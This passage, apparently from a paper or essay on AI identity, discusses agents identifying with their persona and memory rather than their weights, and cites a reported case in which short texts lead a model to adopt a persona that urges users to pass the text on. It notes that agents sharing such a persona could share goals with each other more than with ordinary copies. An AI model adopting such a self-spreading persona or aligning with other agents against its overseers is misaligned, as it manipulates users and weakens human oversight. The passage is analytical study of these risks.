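An agent may also identify more with its persona and memory than with its weights. Suppose a company replaces the model behind an assistant but keeps the assistant's character and notes. An assistant that identified with these would regard the new version as itself, and might regard a copy of its old weights working for someone else as a stranger. Douglas and colleagues describe an early case of personas spreading across models. Short pieces of text lead a model to adopt a persona that encourages users to pass the text on. Agents with such a persona could share more goals with each other than with ordinary copies of the models they run on.
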